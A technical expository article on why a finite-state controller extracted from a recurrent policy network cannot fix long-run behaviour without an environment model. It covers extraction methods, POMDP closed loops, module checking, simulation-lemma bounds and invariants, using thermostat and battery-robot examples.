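# Why an extracted controller does not determine long-run behaviour without a model of its environment

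## What extracting a controller yields

A controller is the part of a system that receives observations, updates a memory and chooses actions. Its environment is everything outside it that produces those observations and responds to those actions, including other agents. In machine learning the controller is often a recurrent neural network, which carries its memory from step to step as a long vector of numbers with no obvious meaning to a human reader. Since the 1990s researchers have worked on extraction, which aims to turn a trained network into an explicit machine that is easier to understand. In the best case this machine is a table that lists the action and the next memory state for each combination of memory state and observation.

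Such a table determines how the controller will behave over thousands or millions of steps only when combined with a model of the environment.

A household thermostat has all the relevant parts. Its observation is a temperature reading, its action is to switch a burner on or off, and its memory is a single bit that records whether it is heating. Its environment is the room, the weather, the boiler and anyone who opens a window. The burner warms the room, the room changes the next reading, and the reading changes the burner. Engineers call this a closed loop because the thermostat and its environment each take the other's output as input. The sequence of readings and burner settings is the trace (many papers call it a trajectory). The thermostat's policy is the rule that maps the history of readings and settings to the next setting. In general, a policy may return probabilities over several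 actions.

### The finite-state controller

A finite-state controller has finitely many memory states. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by four items:

- a finite set N of memory states;
- a start state n₀ in N;
- an action rule δ, which takes the current memory state n and observation z and returns a probability distribution over actions;
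- an update rule η, which takes the same pair and returns a probability distribution over the next memory state.

If the controller is deterministic, each distribution puts all its weight on one option and the two rules fit into a single table. A thermostat that aims to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees, with "idle" as its start state, looks like this:

| Memory state | Reading below 19° | Reading from 19° to 21° | Reading above 21° |
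|---|---|---|---|
| idle | burner on; go to heating | burner off; stay idle | burner off; stay idle |
| heating | burner on; stay heating | burner on; stay heating | burner off; go to idle |

The memory matters in the middle column, where the same reading of 20 degrees leaves the burner off in one state and on in the other.

Some authors use a Moore machine, in which the action depends only on the memory state and an observation affects only which state comes next. Hudák and colleagues let the action depend on the observation as well, which requires fewer memory states, but the two formats are interchangeable for analysing long-run behaviour.

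### Quantized bottleneck insertion

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, start from a recurrent network that already performs its task. At each step the network turns the raw observation, for instance a video-game image, into a vector of features. It combines the features with its hidden state, which is the memory vector, to produce a new hidden state, and it derives the action from the hidden state. Both vectors are continuous, so there are no rows and columns to write down. The procedure makes them discrete and then reads off a machine:

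1. Run the trained network in its target environment and record the observation, the features and the hidden state at every step.
2. Train two autoencoders on these records, one for features and one for hidden states. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Here each unit of the compressed layer can take only the values −1, 0 and +1, which is the "quantized bottleneck".
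3. Insert the autoencoders into the original network at the points where the features and the hidden state pass through. With perfect reconstruction the behaviour would stay the same. Where performance drops, train the combined network further on the original's recorded runs, so that its action probabilities match.
4. Run the combined network and record, at every step, the discrete memory state before, the discrete observation, the discrete memory state after, and the action.
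5. Count the distinct memory states (p of them) and the distinct observations (q of them) in the records, and fill a p × q table with the transitions that occurred.
6. Minimize the machine by merging memory states that are equivalent and observations that have identical effects.

Minimization can make the result much smaller, and it reduced one machine for the Atari game Breakout from 1,898 memory states to 8. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) adapts the same procedure to finite-state controllers whose update rule also takes the latest action as an input. The rule's table therefore needs a column for each observation-action pair.

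### Automata learning from sampled trajectories

Another approach uses only the network's recorded behaviour, not its internals. Hudák and colleagues run the network many times, record the pairs of observation and action, and apply an algorithm called Alergia. Alergia arranges the recorded sequences in a tree in which sequences with the same beginning share a branch, so each node stands for one history. It then merges two nodes if a statistical test (χ² in this version) finds no significant difference between the action distributions that follow them, and if the same check succeeds down their subtrees. The merged nodes become the memory states, and the algorithm estimates the probabilities in δ and η from the data.

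In the thermostat example, the histories "one cold reading" and "two cold readings" have the same future, since the burner would be on at 20 degrees after either one. Alergia would merge them into the state labelled "heating" in the table. The history "one warm reading" leads to a different setting at 20 degrees, so it stays separate.

With unlimited data, Alergia converges to the finite-state controller underlying the network's policy, if one exists. The actual data set held 4,001 steps from each of 256 parallel simulations, a little over a million in total.

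### Where the entries come from

A complete table has an entry for every pair of memory state and observation, so the thermostat's table has six. Blanks matter because the controller does not select its observations, and a pair that never came up during extraction may come up later.

Bottleneck insertion, as Koul and colleagues describe it, does not guarantee a complete transition table, since the table records only transitions that occurred in the runs. In a follow-up paper, *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) extracted a machine for Pong with 383 memory states and 369 observations before minimization, so a complete table would have 141,327 cells. A run fills at most one new cell per step, and in a deterministic game a deterministic machine goes through the same cells every time. The Pong record contained no memory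 state at which the next state depended on the observation, so it does not show how the machine would branch if the game took another course. When the same group tried Atari games with randomness, different episodes produced mostly different discrete states, which suggests that more runs would have kept adding rows.

Minimization can hide missing entries in a machine's table. Koul and colleagues use a 1959 method by Paull and Unger for machines whose tables are incompletely specified. Methods of this kind can merge two states as long as their known entries do not conflict, and the merged state keeps the entries of both. The smaller machine may therefore look complete even though some of its entries were recorded for only one of the merged states.

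The controller's own actions narrow the sample further. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) study controllers that move over a grid of symbols and read one cell at a time. Each move constrains what the controller reads next, and they point out that a task's valid inputs may never exercise all the transitions the controller could make. Similarly, if a thermostat is tested only in summer, the column for readings below 19 degrees stays empty, however long the test lasts.

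Hudák and colleagues fill every cell with a second method. They train a substitute network, which has a fixed number of discrete memory states, to imitate the original on the sampled trajectories. They then feed the substitute each combination of memory state and observation and record its response. The resulting table has no blanks, but where a combination never occurred in the trajectories, the entry is the substitute's extrapolation, and nobody has compared it with the original network. The set of tested entries therefore still depends on which combinations came up in the training environment.

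An omission of this sort can leave the extracted machine stuck. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The original network did this, but the extracted machine did not, so the game stalled until it timed out. Koul and colleagues attribute the failure to poor reconstruction of a rarely visited part of the game, even though they had mixed random actions into the training runs to make the data more varied.

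One way to avoid depending on trajectories is to query the network directly. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this for networks that accept or reject strings of symbols. Its algorithm can submit any string to the network, and it builds a candidate automaton from the answers. It then compares the candidate with a coarse discretization of the network's state space, and uses each disagreement to correct the candidate or refine the discretization. The search goes well beyond the training data. One network had correctly classified all of its 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings as valid or invalid email addresses, but within two seconds the algorithm found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". This is a good reason to distrust agreement on a sample. Weiss and colleagues note that even convergence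 does not guarantee that the automaton and the network are equivalent. Koul and colleagues add that such query methods do not apply directly to policies, which have to output actions rather than just accept or reject a string.

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) identifies reliance on a finite set of explored inputs as the major limitation of all the extraction algorithms it reviews. *ReShap* (2026) distils networks into decision trees and regressions rather than finite-state machines. It fits them to the states that the trained policy visits and describes the data as consistent with the policy "by construction", which is correct for those states.

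### What a complete table leaves open

Suppose better methods remove all these defects, and the table is complete and agrees with the network everywhere. Given any sequence of observations, anyone can then start in n₀ and work out by hand which actions the controller would take, or with what probabilities. But the table does not specify which observations will arrive or what effects the actions will have.

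The formula that Hudák and colleagues give for the closed loop makes the missing part visible. They describe the environment by a set of states s, a start state s₀, a function O that assigns an observation to each state, and a function T that gives the probability of each next state after each action. Controller and environment together then form a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone fixes the probabilities of the next one. Its states are pairs of an environment state and a memory state, and the probability of moving from (s, n) to (s′, n′) is

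η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a), with z = O(s).

Extraction supplies η, δ and n₀, but not T, O or s₀, and without those there is no chain to analyse. A thermostat with the same six entries switches its burner on and off all winter in a snug flat, but may never switch it off in a home with an undersized boiler and a window open in January.

This gap is easy to confuse with two others. One is an unfaithful extraction, where the table doesn't match the network, as with the fire button in Breakout. The remedy is to study the network more closely, which can achieve a lot for small machines. Papazov and colleagues prove that the controllers they extracted carry out exactly the intended procedures for binary and decimal arithmetic and for simulating Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. To prove the same of the neural networks themselves, they need further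 assumptions, which they support with experiments.

The other similar case is a closed system that is fully known but takes a lot of computation to simulate. If a deterministic controller with |N| memory states runs in a deterministic environment with |S| states, and both are fully specified, the loop has only |S| · |N| joint states. It must return to an earlier one within that many steps, and from then on it repeats forever. The long-run behaviour is therefore already fixed, and anyone with enough computing time can find it. If chance is involved, the Markov chain gives probabilities instead of a single course of events. The question of long-run behaviour is well posed in this case even if the number of joint states is enormous. The table alone does not make it well posed, because T, O and s₀ are still missing and more computing power cannot supply them.

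From here on, we assume the extraction is perfect unless stated otherwise. This is generous, given how the tables are produced, and it rules out the objection that a better extraction method would be enough to determine long-run behaviour.

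## A proof that one controller can have several long-run outcomes

We can prove that a controller's table does not determine its long-run behaviour by finding one table that leads to different outcomes in two environments. A robot with two rules and a battery light is one example. Changing a single number in its environment makes its eventual destruction certain instead of its survival, and a trial of a hundred steps would probably not reveal the difference.

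### Controller and environment as one Markov chain

Papers on finite-state controllers usually call an environment described by a transition function T and an observation function O a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A controller running in a POMDP gives the Markov chain from the previous section, which in the version of Hudák and colleagues moves from (s, n) to (s′, n′) with probability

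η(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ δ(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a), with z = O(s).

The action rule δ and the update rule η come from the table, while T and O come from the environment. The sum runs over all actions because several of them may lead to s′. Since T appears in every term, the table alone can show at most that some of the chain's entries are zero (where η is zero, for instance). The controller still determines which parts of T matter. If the table always specifies "work" in some state, the chain does not depend on the values T assigns to "dock" in that state.

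Other papers define the step slightly differently. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2014) splits it into three random draws: an action, then the next environment state, then a new memory state that depends on the old one, the action and the new observation. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) allows for noisy sensors by including another environment factor, Z(o | a, s′), the probability of reading o on arrival in s′ after action a. With noisy sensors, the environment therefore affects each transition through both the next state and the controller's reading.

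The start state s₀ is also part of the environment. *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021) gives a five-state example in which the controller starts in one of three places at random. It receives the same observation in all three, so its table does not distinguish them. A controller that always goes "up" reaches the target from one of these places and fails from the other two, so its probability of success is 1/3.

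### A robot with two rules

The robot's battery light reads either "ok" or "low". Its controller has one memory state and two rules: work if the light is ok, and dock if it is low. Each working step turns the light from ok to low with probability 0.1. Each docking step restores the battery with probability r, destroys the robot with probability d, and otherwise leaves the light on low.

With a single memory state, η is always 1, so the pairs reduce to three environment states. The probability of going from ok to low, for example, is 1 · T(low | ok, work) + 0 · T(low | ok, dock) = 0.1. The whole chain looks like this:

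| From | Action | To ok | To low | To destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ok | work | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| low | dock | r | 1 − r − d | d |
| destroyed | none that matters | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A destroyed robot observes nothing, but the formula needs an observation for every state, so we assume the light stays on low in the destroyed state. This choice doesn't affect what happens to the robot, because no action leads out of that state.

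The expected life follows from the value equation that Hudák and colleagues attach to the chain. The value of a state is the expected reward of the current step plus the average value of the state that comes next. If every step that the robot starts intact earns a reward of 1, the value is the expected number of steps up to and including the fatal one. Writing E_ok and E_low for the values of the two live states gives

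E_ok = 1 + 0.9 · E_ok + 0.1 · E_low

E_low = 1 + r · E_ok + (1 − r − d) · E_low.

The first equation simplifies to E_ok = 10 + E_low, which is the ten steps of work that a full battery allows on average, plus whatever follows. Substituting this into the second leaves d · E_low = 10r + 1. The expected life from a full battery is therefore

E_ok = 10 + (10r + 1)/d = (10(r + d) + 1)/d.

Three docks give three different results for the same two rules:

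| Dock | r | d | Expected life in steps | Chance of destruction within 100 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast but risky | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1,010 | about 9% | certain destruction |
| slow and risky | 0.1 | 0.01 | 210 | about 37% | certain destruction |
| fast and safe | 0.9 | 0 | unbounded | 0% | certain survival |

The gap between 1,010 and 210 comes entirely from the working steps. Both risky docks have a 1% chance of destroying the robot at each docking step, so with either one the robot takes 100 docking steps on average before it is destroyed. The fast dock restores the battery in 90 of those steps. With the initial charge, that gives 91 periods of work at ten steps each, or 910 working steps. The slow dock restores the battery in only ten of them, which gives 11 periods, or 110 working steps.

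If d is 0, the equations have no finite solution, because the second one would require 10r + 1 = 0. The robot is certain to survive, because no transition leads from a live state to destruction. If d is greater than 0, however small, the robot is certain to be destroyed eventually. From either live state, the chance that it is destroyed within the next two steps is at least 0.1 · d, so the chance that it survives 2k steps is at most (1 − 0.1d)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

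The fast risky dock and the fast safe dock have the same states, actions, observations and start state, and differ only in what T assigns to docking. A procedure whose only input is the controller's table must return the same answer for both, so its answer to "will the robot survive?" is wrong for at least one.

Hudák and colleagues use the term hidden-model POMDP for a finite family of environments like these, which share their states, actions and observations but differ in T or in the rewards. One controller induces a Markov chain in each environment, and its robust value is its score in the worst of them. The robot's robust value over the three docks is 210 steps. This value depends on the family as much as on the controller, so adding a dock that destroys the robot on first contact (r = 0, d = 1) would lower it to 11.

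### What a hundred-step trial reveals

Testing the robot without an environment model would usually fail to reveal that the fast dock is risky. About one step in ten is a docking step, so a 100-step trial with the fast dock contains roughly ten of them, each with a 1% risk of destroying the robot. Applying the chain's probabilities a hundred times gives a 9.3% chance of destruction. In the other 90.7% of trials the robot survives, as it always does with the safe dock.

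A clean trial is therefore weak evidence that the dock is safe. Someone who first thinks the two docks equally likely should raise the probability of the safe one from 50% to 52%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at the risky dock, the engineer would need 31 separate trials of this length, or one run of about 3,000 steps.

The same trial measures r quite well. The robot spends about nine steps per visit at the slow dock and about one at the fast dock, so a few visits are enough to tell them apart. But r only sets the pace of the work, whereas the long run depends on whether d is zero, and the trial reveals very little about an event that happens once in a hundred docking steps. This is a reason to run longer trials and to inspect the dock directly. Short trials are still useful, since with d at 0.3 the danger would show up almost at once.

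### Different observations, or the same trace and a different world

The controller uses the same table at all three docks, but the observations it receives depend on the dock. At the slow dock, "low" readings come in long runs, so the controller spends more of its time applying the second rule.

Kraske and colleagues study this effect with the controller and terrain fixed and only the sensor varying. In their example, a rover chooses between a corridor that may contain impassable sand and a longer route without that risk. Sand is passable if its grains are large and smooth or small and angular. The rover measures size, then texture, and either reading may be wrong. Suppose the sand is large and angular, and therefore impassable. If the rover has correctly read "large", a false reading of "smooth" sends it into the sand. If it has wrongly read "small", the same false reading sends it along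 the longer route, and it arrives. With a fixed error rate, the sensor therefore makes texture errors that hurt after one size reading and help after the other. If the errors may depend on the history, they can occur only when they hurt, and the value can drop close to zero in both cases.

The result therefore depends on how inaccurate the sensor is and whether its errors are related to the controller's earlier readings. Kraske and colleagues instead fix the controller and compute how large an error it can tolerate before its value falls below a threshold. Similarly, *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) looks for the largest set of deviations under which a fixed system still satisfies a property.

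The outcome can also differ when the observations are exactly the same. Suppose two buildings each have the fast safe dock and a circuit in the wall that the robot cannot sense. In one building the circuit can carry the load. In the other, each docking step burns it out with probability 0.01, and the burnt-out circuit has no effect on the battery or the light. Every possible trace has the same probability in both buildings, but in the second the circuit will eventually burn out with certainty, after 1,001 steps on average. Longer trials were a slow but effective way to tell the risky dock from the safe one. They cannot tell these two buildings apart if the engineer looks only at the robot's own records, so someone has to check the wall itself.

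Software engineers who specify control systems make this distinction. Jackson's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* defines a requirement as a desired relationship among phenomena in the environment, while a specification may mention only phenomena that the environment shares with the machine. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* applies this to a car whose handbrake comes off automatically. The controller can read an engine signal and set a brake signal, and its specification is to set the brake signal to "off" if the engine signal is "up".

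The driver, however, cares about the brake, not the signal. To connect the two, the designers have to assume that the engine signal is up exactly when the engine is revving up, that the brake comes off exactly when the brake signal is off, and that the engine revs up exactly when the driver wants to start. Van Lamsweerde points out that the last assumption fails on a hot day, when the air conditioning raises the engine speed. The controller then reads "up" and sends "off", producing the same trace as a normal start. The specification still holds, but the brake comes off while the car is standing and the driver doesn't want to start.

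With a sensor for the air conditioning, or for the circuit in the wall, the trace would include the missing fact. But adding one would also change the set of observations, so the old table would no longer be complete, and using the new sensor would require another assumption about how its readings relate to the world. Zave, who developed the framework with Jackson, writes that for requirements the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". That is a little too strong for a controller, because some useful properties follow from the table alone.

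### Properties that the table settles

A trace property is a condition on the sequence of observations and actions, such as "the robot never works on a step when the light is low". If the controller is deterministic and its table is complete, a trace property holds in every environment exactly when it holds on every possible sequence of observations.

One direction is immediate. Every environment produces some sequence of observations, and the controller's response to that sequence is fixed. If the property holds on all sequences, it holds on this one.

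For the other direction, suppose the property fails on some sequence z₀, z₁, z₂, …. We can build an environment whose states are the numbers 0, 1, 2, …, which produces the observation zₖ in state k and moves from k to k + 1 whatever the controller does. The controller then receives exactly this sequence, so the property fails in this environment. If the failure shows up after finitely many steps, finitely many states are enough, because the environment can stay in the state reached at that point and repeat its observation forever.

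The criterion makes it possible to check such properties without knowing the environment. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Module Checking Revisited*, describe the check in terms of a "maximal environment", which permits every input at every step. If a requirement on all traces holds there, it holds in every other environment, because other environments only remove possibilities. For a finite-state controller, the check means following every column of the table from every memory state the controller can reach. *Module checking*, the original paper on the subject, shows that in the linear-time paradigm, where a specification is a condition on individual traces, checking a system against all environments is equivalent to ordinary verification.

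The thermostat from the previous section has several properties of this kind. Its burner setting is "on" at every reading below 19 degrees and "off" at every reading above 21. Once a cold reading has switched the burner on, it stays on until a reading above 21 arrives. If no reading ever falls below 19, the burner never comes on. These properties follow from the table's six entries alone, so they hold in a snug flat, a draughty house or a laboratory where somebody feeds the thermostat made-up readings. A safety engineer may need a property like these, such as a guarantee that a machine never sends a certain command. But "the burner goes off again and again" is false if every reading is below 19, so the table alone doesn't determine whether it is true.

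Each of the proof's conditions excludes some cases. One condition is that the controller's table must be complete. Kraske and colleagues define memory updates only for observations that can occur under the expected model, because designers and solvers commonly leave the rest out. If any other observation were replayed, such a controller would have no defined update, and even its trace properties would be undetermined.

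Another condition is that the controller makes no random choices. Suppose a controller tosses a coin at each step and outputs heads or tails, and the property to check is "at some point the next observation differs from the last output". On any fixed sequence of observations, the property holds with probability 1, because the coin will eventually disagree with the sequence. But an environment that sends each output back as the next observation makes the property fail every time. For a randomizing controller, it is therefore not enough to check each fixed sequence separately. The check must cover every trace that the controller's table permits, combining all observations with all possible coin tosses. A deterministic controller doesn't need this broader check, because even an environment that reacts to its actions ends up delivering one particular sequence.

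The criterion also does not cover statements about what can happen. Kupferman and Vardi give the example of a machine that dispenses ham or cheese sandwiches on request. With customers of every taste, it can always serve ham later, but the same machine cannot if nobody in the queue likes ham. Similarly, "the robot can always get back to work" is true if the light may show anything, but false at a dock that never restores the battery. Verifying such statements for all environments requires considering every way an environment might restrict the inputs. *Enriched μ-Calculi Module Checking* (Ferrante, Murano and Parente, 2008) cites the known result that, for the standard branching-time logics, which can express such statements, this is exponentially harder in the length of the specification than ordinary verification.

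### Why no world outcome is among them

A world outcome is a fact about the environment's state, such as the circuit burning out or the house staying above freezing all winter. An outcome is non-trivial if at least one possible course of the environment's state includes it and at least one does not. No controller's table determines whether a non-trivial outcome occurs.

The proof reuses the replay construction. Environments A and B both replay the same arbitrary sequence of observations to the controller. Regardless of the controller's actions, A develops in a way that includes the outcome, and B develops in a way that excludes it. Because the observations are the same, the controller acts in the same way in both environments (or, if it randomizes, with the same probabilities), but the outcome occurs only in A. The proof doesn't depend on any feature of the controller, so it applies to all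 controllers, including ones much more sophisticated than a thermostat.

The proof also covers outcomes that the sensors seem to measure directly. The thermostat's table specifies that the setting is "on" when the *reading* is below 19 degrees, but it does not determine whether the burner fires when the room is cold. If the thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, the thermostat stays idle while the pipes freeze. If the thermometer works but the igniter is broken, the setting is "on" and there is no flame.

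Environments A and B are unrealistic, since real rooms and docks respond to what a controller does. The theorem rules out guarantees that hold in every environment, so excluding the unrealistic ones may make a guarantee possible. But excluding them requires stating how readings relate to temperatures and how burner settings relate to heat, which is already at least a rough environment model. Excluding them is also not enough, because the three docks are all ordinary and the robot still lasts anywhere from 210 steps to forever, depending on the dock.

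The model need not be exact, either. In the formula 10 + (10r + 1)/d, expected life rises with r and falls with d. Suppose an engineer can establish that a working step drains the battery with probability 0.1, that r is at least 0.9 and that d is at most 0.01. The two rules then guarantee an expected life of at least 1,010 steps at any dock within those limits, and the engineer doesn't need to know which one the robot uses. The table establishes that the robot docks whenever the light is low. The rest of the guarantee depends on assumptions about batteries and docks, which have to be supported by evidence about those batteries and docks.

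## What theory says a long-horizon guarantee must assume

A long-horizon guarantee is a proved statement about a closed loop over many steps or for all time, such as "the robot has an expected life of at least 500 steps". This statement is neither true nor false of the battery robot's two rules alone, because a robot following them has an expected life of 210 steps at one dock and 1,010 at another. It becomes true or false once someone specifies the dock and several other assumptions behind the calculation.

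*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) distinguishes abstract guarantees from operational ones. An abstract guarantee is a property of a model, such as that a robot with r = 0.9 and d = 0.01 has an expected life of 1,010 steps. An operational guarantee is a property of a real system in its surroundings, such as the same expected life for the robot in this basement. Arithmetic is enough to prove the abstract guarantee, but the operational one follows only if certain testable conditions, which the paper calls assumptions, link the model to the basement.

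### What has to be fixed

Li and colleagues derived 14 kinds of assumption from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring. Most of them concern six factors, each of which can change what happens to the robot.

- The starting states. A robot that starts with a low battery lasts ten steps fewer on average than one that starts with a full one. In other systems the start matters more, since no controller can keep a plane on the taxiway if it starts on the grass.
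- The dynamics, including whether actions have their intended effects. If each working step drained the battery with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the expected life at the fast risky dock would drop from 1,010 steps to 555.
- What the controller observes. If the light sticks on "ok", the robot keeps working with a low battery. The three-state chain has no entry for that case, because a robot with an accurate light never does it.
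- Who else acts. A second robot may occupy the dock, or a cleaner may unplug it. If their behaviour depends on what the robot does, a fixed value of r cannot describe it.
- Whether any of this changes over time. Suppose an improving dock destroys the robot with probability 1% at the first docking step, 0.5% at the second, 0.25% at the third, and so on. These risks add up to 2%, so the robot has at least a 98% chance of surviving for ever. With a constant risk of 1%, its destruction is certain.
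- Which variables the model leaves out. The circuit in the wall was one example. A missing variable can also spoil the numbers that the model does contain. If docking is dangerous only when the dock is still hot from the step before, no single value of d describes it, and the chain can give wrong results even if d is right on average.

Two of the 14 kinds of assumption concern the mathematical regularity and architecture of neural networks. A perfect extraction makes them unnecessary for the controller, because the table replaces the network. They are still needed for any separate network that turns camera images into the controller's observations, because that network is part of the environment.

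The claim must also specify which runs it covers. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses a strict reading, on which a requirement must hold in every possible run, however unlikely. At the fast risky dock, a fully charged robot has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed within two steps. "The robot survives the first two steps" is therefore false on the strict reading, although "the robot survives the first two steps with probability 99.9%" is true.

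### Environment classes

A guarantee's environment class is the set of environments it covers. A larger class is more likely to include the real environment, but fewer guarantees hold for all of its members. The table lists five kinds of class, starting with the strongest assumption.

| Environment class | Example for the robot | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| one known model | r = 0.9 and d = 0.01 at every step | exact figures: an expected life of 1,010 steps, a 9.3% chance of destruction within 100 |
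| finite family | one of the three docks | the score in the worst member: 210 steps |
| bounded uncertainty | r at least 0.9, d at most 0.01 | a bound for every member: at least 1,010 steps |
| contract | if the light never stays low for more than five readings in a row | then the robot works on at least one step in any six |
| any environment | no assumption | trace properties: the robot docks whenever the light is low |

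The finite family has a lower figure than the bounded set because it includes the slow dock, which the bounded set excludes. Taking the worst member doesn't require saying how likely each dock is, as averaging would. Averaging could also mislead, because the safe dock makes the average life infinite, which hides the 210 steps at the slow one.

For a bounded set, the engineer must also decide whether the unknown numbers stay constant. If d is constant, greater than 0 and at most 0.01, the robot is certain to be destroyed eventually. If d may change within that range from one docking step to the next, the class includes the improving dock, and destruction is no longer certain. The lower bound of 1,010 steps holds either way, because no sequence of permitted values is worse than r = 0.9 and d = 0.01 at every step.

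Zhang and colleagues ask how large the bounded set can be for a given controller. They define the controller's tolerance as the largest set of environment parameters under which it still meets its requirement. In one of their examples, a simulated car must stay between two boundaries and under a speed limit, and two parameters set how strongly the car responds to steering and speed commands. The trained controller keeps the car between the boundaries at the default values but not at some others. Zhang and colleagues consider it intractable to compute the whole tolerance of a black-box controller in a random environment, so they search for small deviations that cause a failure, although an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that the controller is safe.

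*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* lets the designer exclude deviations that are physically impossible. A designer who doesn't yet know which ones to exclude can run the analysis without constraints and use the result to decide which constraints to add.

A contract has the form "if the environment satisfies A, the system satisfies G". A can restrict sequences of observations without mentioning probabilities. For the thermostat, A could be "whenever the burner is on, a reading above 21 degrees eventually arrives", and G could be "the burner is off again and again". If the environment violates A, the contract guarantees nothing. Contracts are useful when different teams build the two sides, because each team gets a condition it can check separately.

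Sometimes each side's assumption is the other side's guarantee, and *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) mentions proof rules for such cases. This circular reasoning needs care. Suppose the robot enters the dock once the dock has opened, and the dock opens once the robot has entered. Both contracts hold if the dock never opens and the robot never enters, so they don't guarantee that the robot will ever recharge. One way to make a circular argument sound is to show that each side behaves correctly at a given step if the other has done so at all earlier steps.

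### How small model errors grow

An engineer who relies on one known model will usually have some of its numbers slightly wrong. We can see how these errors affect a long-run prediction by comparing how the same controller runs in the model and in the true environment.

The error for a given state and action is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of next-state probabilities, and ε is the largest error over all states and actions. A docking step at the fast safe dock leads to ok, low and destroyed with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0. At the fast risky dock, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. The absolute differences add up to 0.02, so the error is 0.01. Working steps have no error, so ε is 0.01 for the robot.

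The two lists always share at least 1 − ε of their probability. A simulation can therefore use shared random draws to keep the runs together for as long as possible:

1. Start both runs in the same environment state and memory state.
2. At each step, use the same draw for the controller's random choices in both runs. For the environment, the shared draw gives both runs the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε.
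3. Repeat this for as long as the runs are together. The chance that they are still together after T steps is at least (1 − ε)ᵀ.

The chance that the runs diverge within T steps is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this bound is about 63%. The model's probability for any event in the first T steps can be wrong by at most the same amount.

This bound is a worst case. Over 100 steps, the robot's chance of destruction is 0% at the safe dock and 9.3% at the risky one. That gap is much smaller than the 63% bound because only about one step in ten is a docking step. But as T grows, both the bound and the actual gap approach 100%. To keep the bound below 5% for a million steps, ε could be at most about 5 in 100 million.

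Reinforcement learning often measures long-run performance by discounted reward, in which a reward t steps ahead has a weight of γᵗ, for a discount factor γ below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. In 2002 Kearns and Singh introduced the simulation lemma, which limits how far a controller's value in a model can be from its value in the true environment. If both have the same rewards, the lemma in its usual form is

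|V_true − V_model| ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) writes the right-hand side with an extra 2 in the denominator because it doesn't halve the differences when measuring the error.

The square arises because an error at one step can affect all later reward, worth up to 1/(1 − γ), and such an error can occur at every step, which contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ). *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon and notes that the loss grows with its square. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9, but 99 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99, which excludes almost nothing.

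Lobel and Parr show that the usual proof overestimates the damage, because it adds a new error of ε at every step even when the runs have already parted. Their own proof counts only the probability that the model and the true environment still share, which gives the bound

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

The bound is 0.83 out of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 49.7 out of 100 at γ = 0.99. They also prove that no smaller bound in terms of γ and ε is possible, by giving two environments that reach it. In one, the controller earns a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other, each step carries a risk ε of ending all further reward, as it would for a robot that could be destroyed at any step and not just when it docks.

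The battery robot's values at the two docks differ by less than any of these bounds allows. If it earns 1 for every step that it starts intact and γ is 0.99, its value is 100 at the safe dock and about 91 at the risky one, a difference of about 9. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states a version of the lemma that comes closer to this difference. Its constant is twice the usual one, but it uses the average error over the states and actions that the controller visits in the model instead of the largest error. Since the robot docks on about a tenth of its steps, this version limits the difference to about 20.

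*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr for the view that improvements must now come from how a simulator learns, not from tighter analysis. This holds for bounds that use only γ and ε. But the robot example shows how much difference it makes to know where the model's errors are and how often the controller goes there. An extracted table helps the engineer work this out.

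In some systems, errors fade instead of accumulating. If a model starts with a room one degree too warm, the walls lose slightly more heat in the model than in reality, and the gap closes. Control theorists call a closed loop contracting if any two of its runs approach each other at an exponential rate. Suppose that at each step the gap between the predicted and true temperatures shrinks by a tenth and model error adds at most 0.01 degrees. If the gap starts at zero, it never exceeds 0.1 degrees, however long the run. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) gives a method for verifying contraction for neural controllers and demonstrates it on an inverted pendulum. The method requires known equations of motion, and the result applies only within a stated region of states. It would not help with the battery robot, because the states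 of a destroyed robot and an intact one never converge.

### Invariants and barrier certificates

An invariant is a set of joint controller and environment states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. To prove that a bad state never occurs, it is enough to find a set that passes three checks:

1. Every possible starting state is in the set.
2. From every state in the set, every next state that the environment class allows is also in the set.
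3. No bad state is in the set.

If the loop starts in the set, it is still there after one step, therefore after two, and so on indefinitely. The checks involve only single steps, so the proof does not depend on the length of the horizon.

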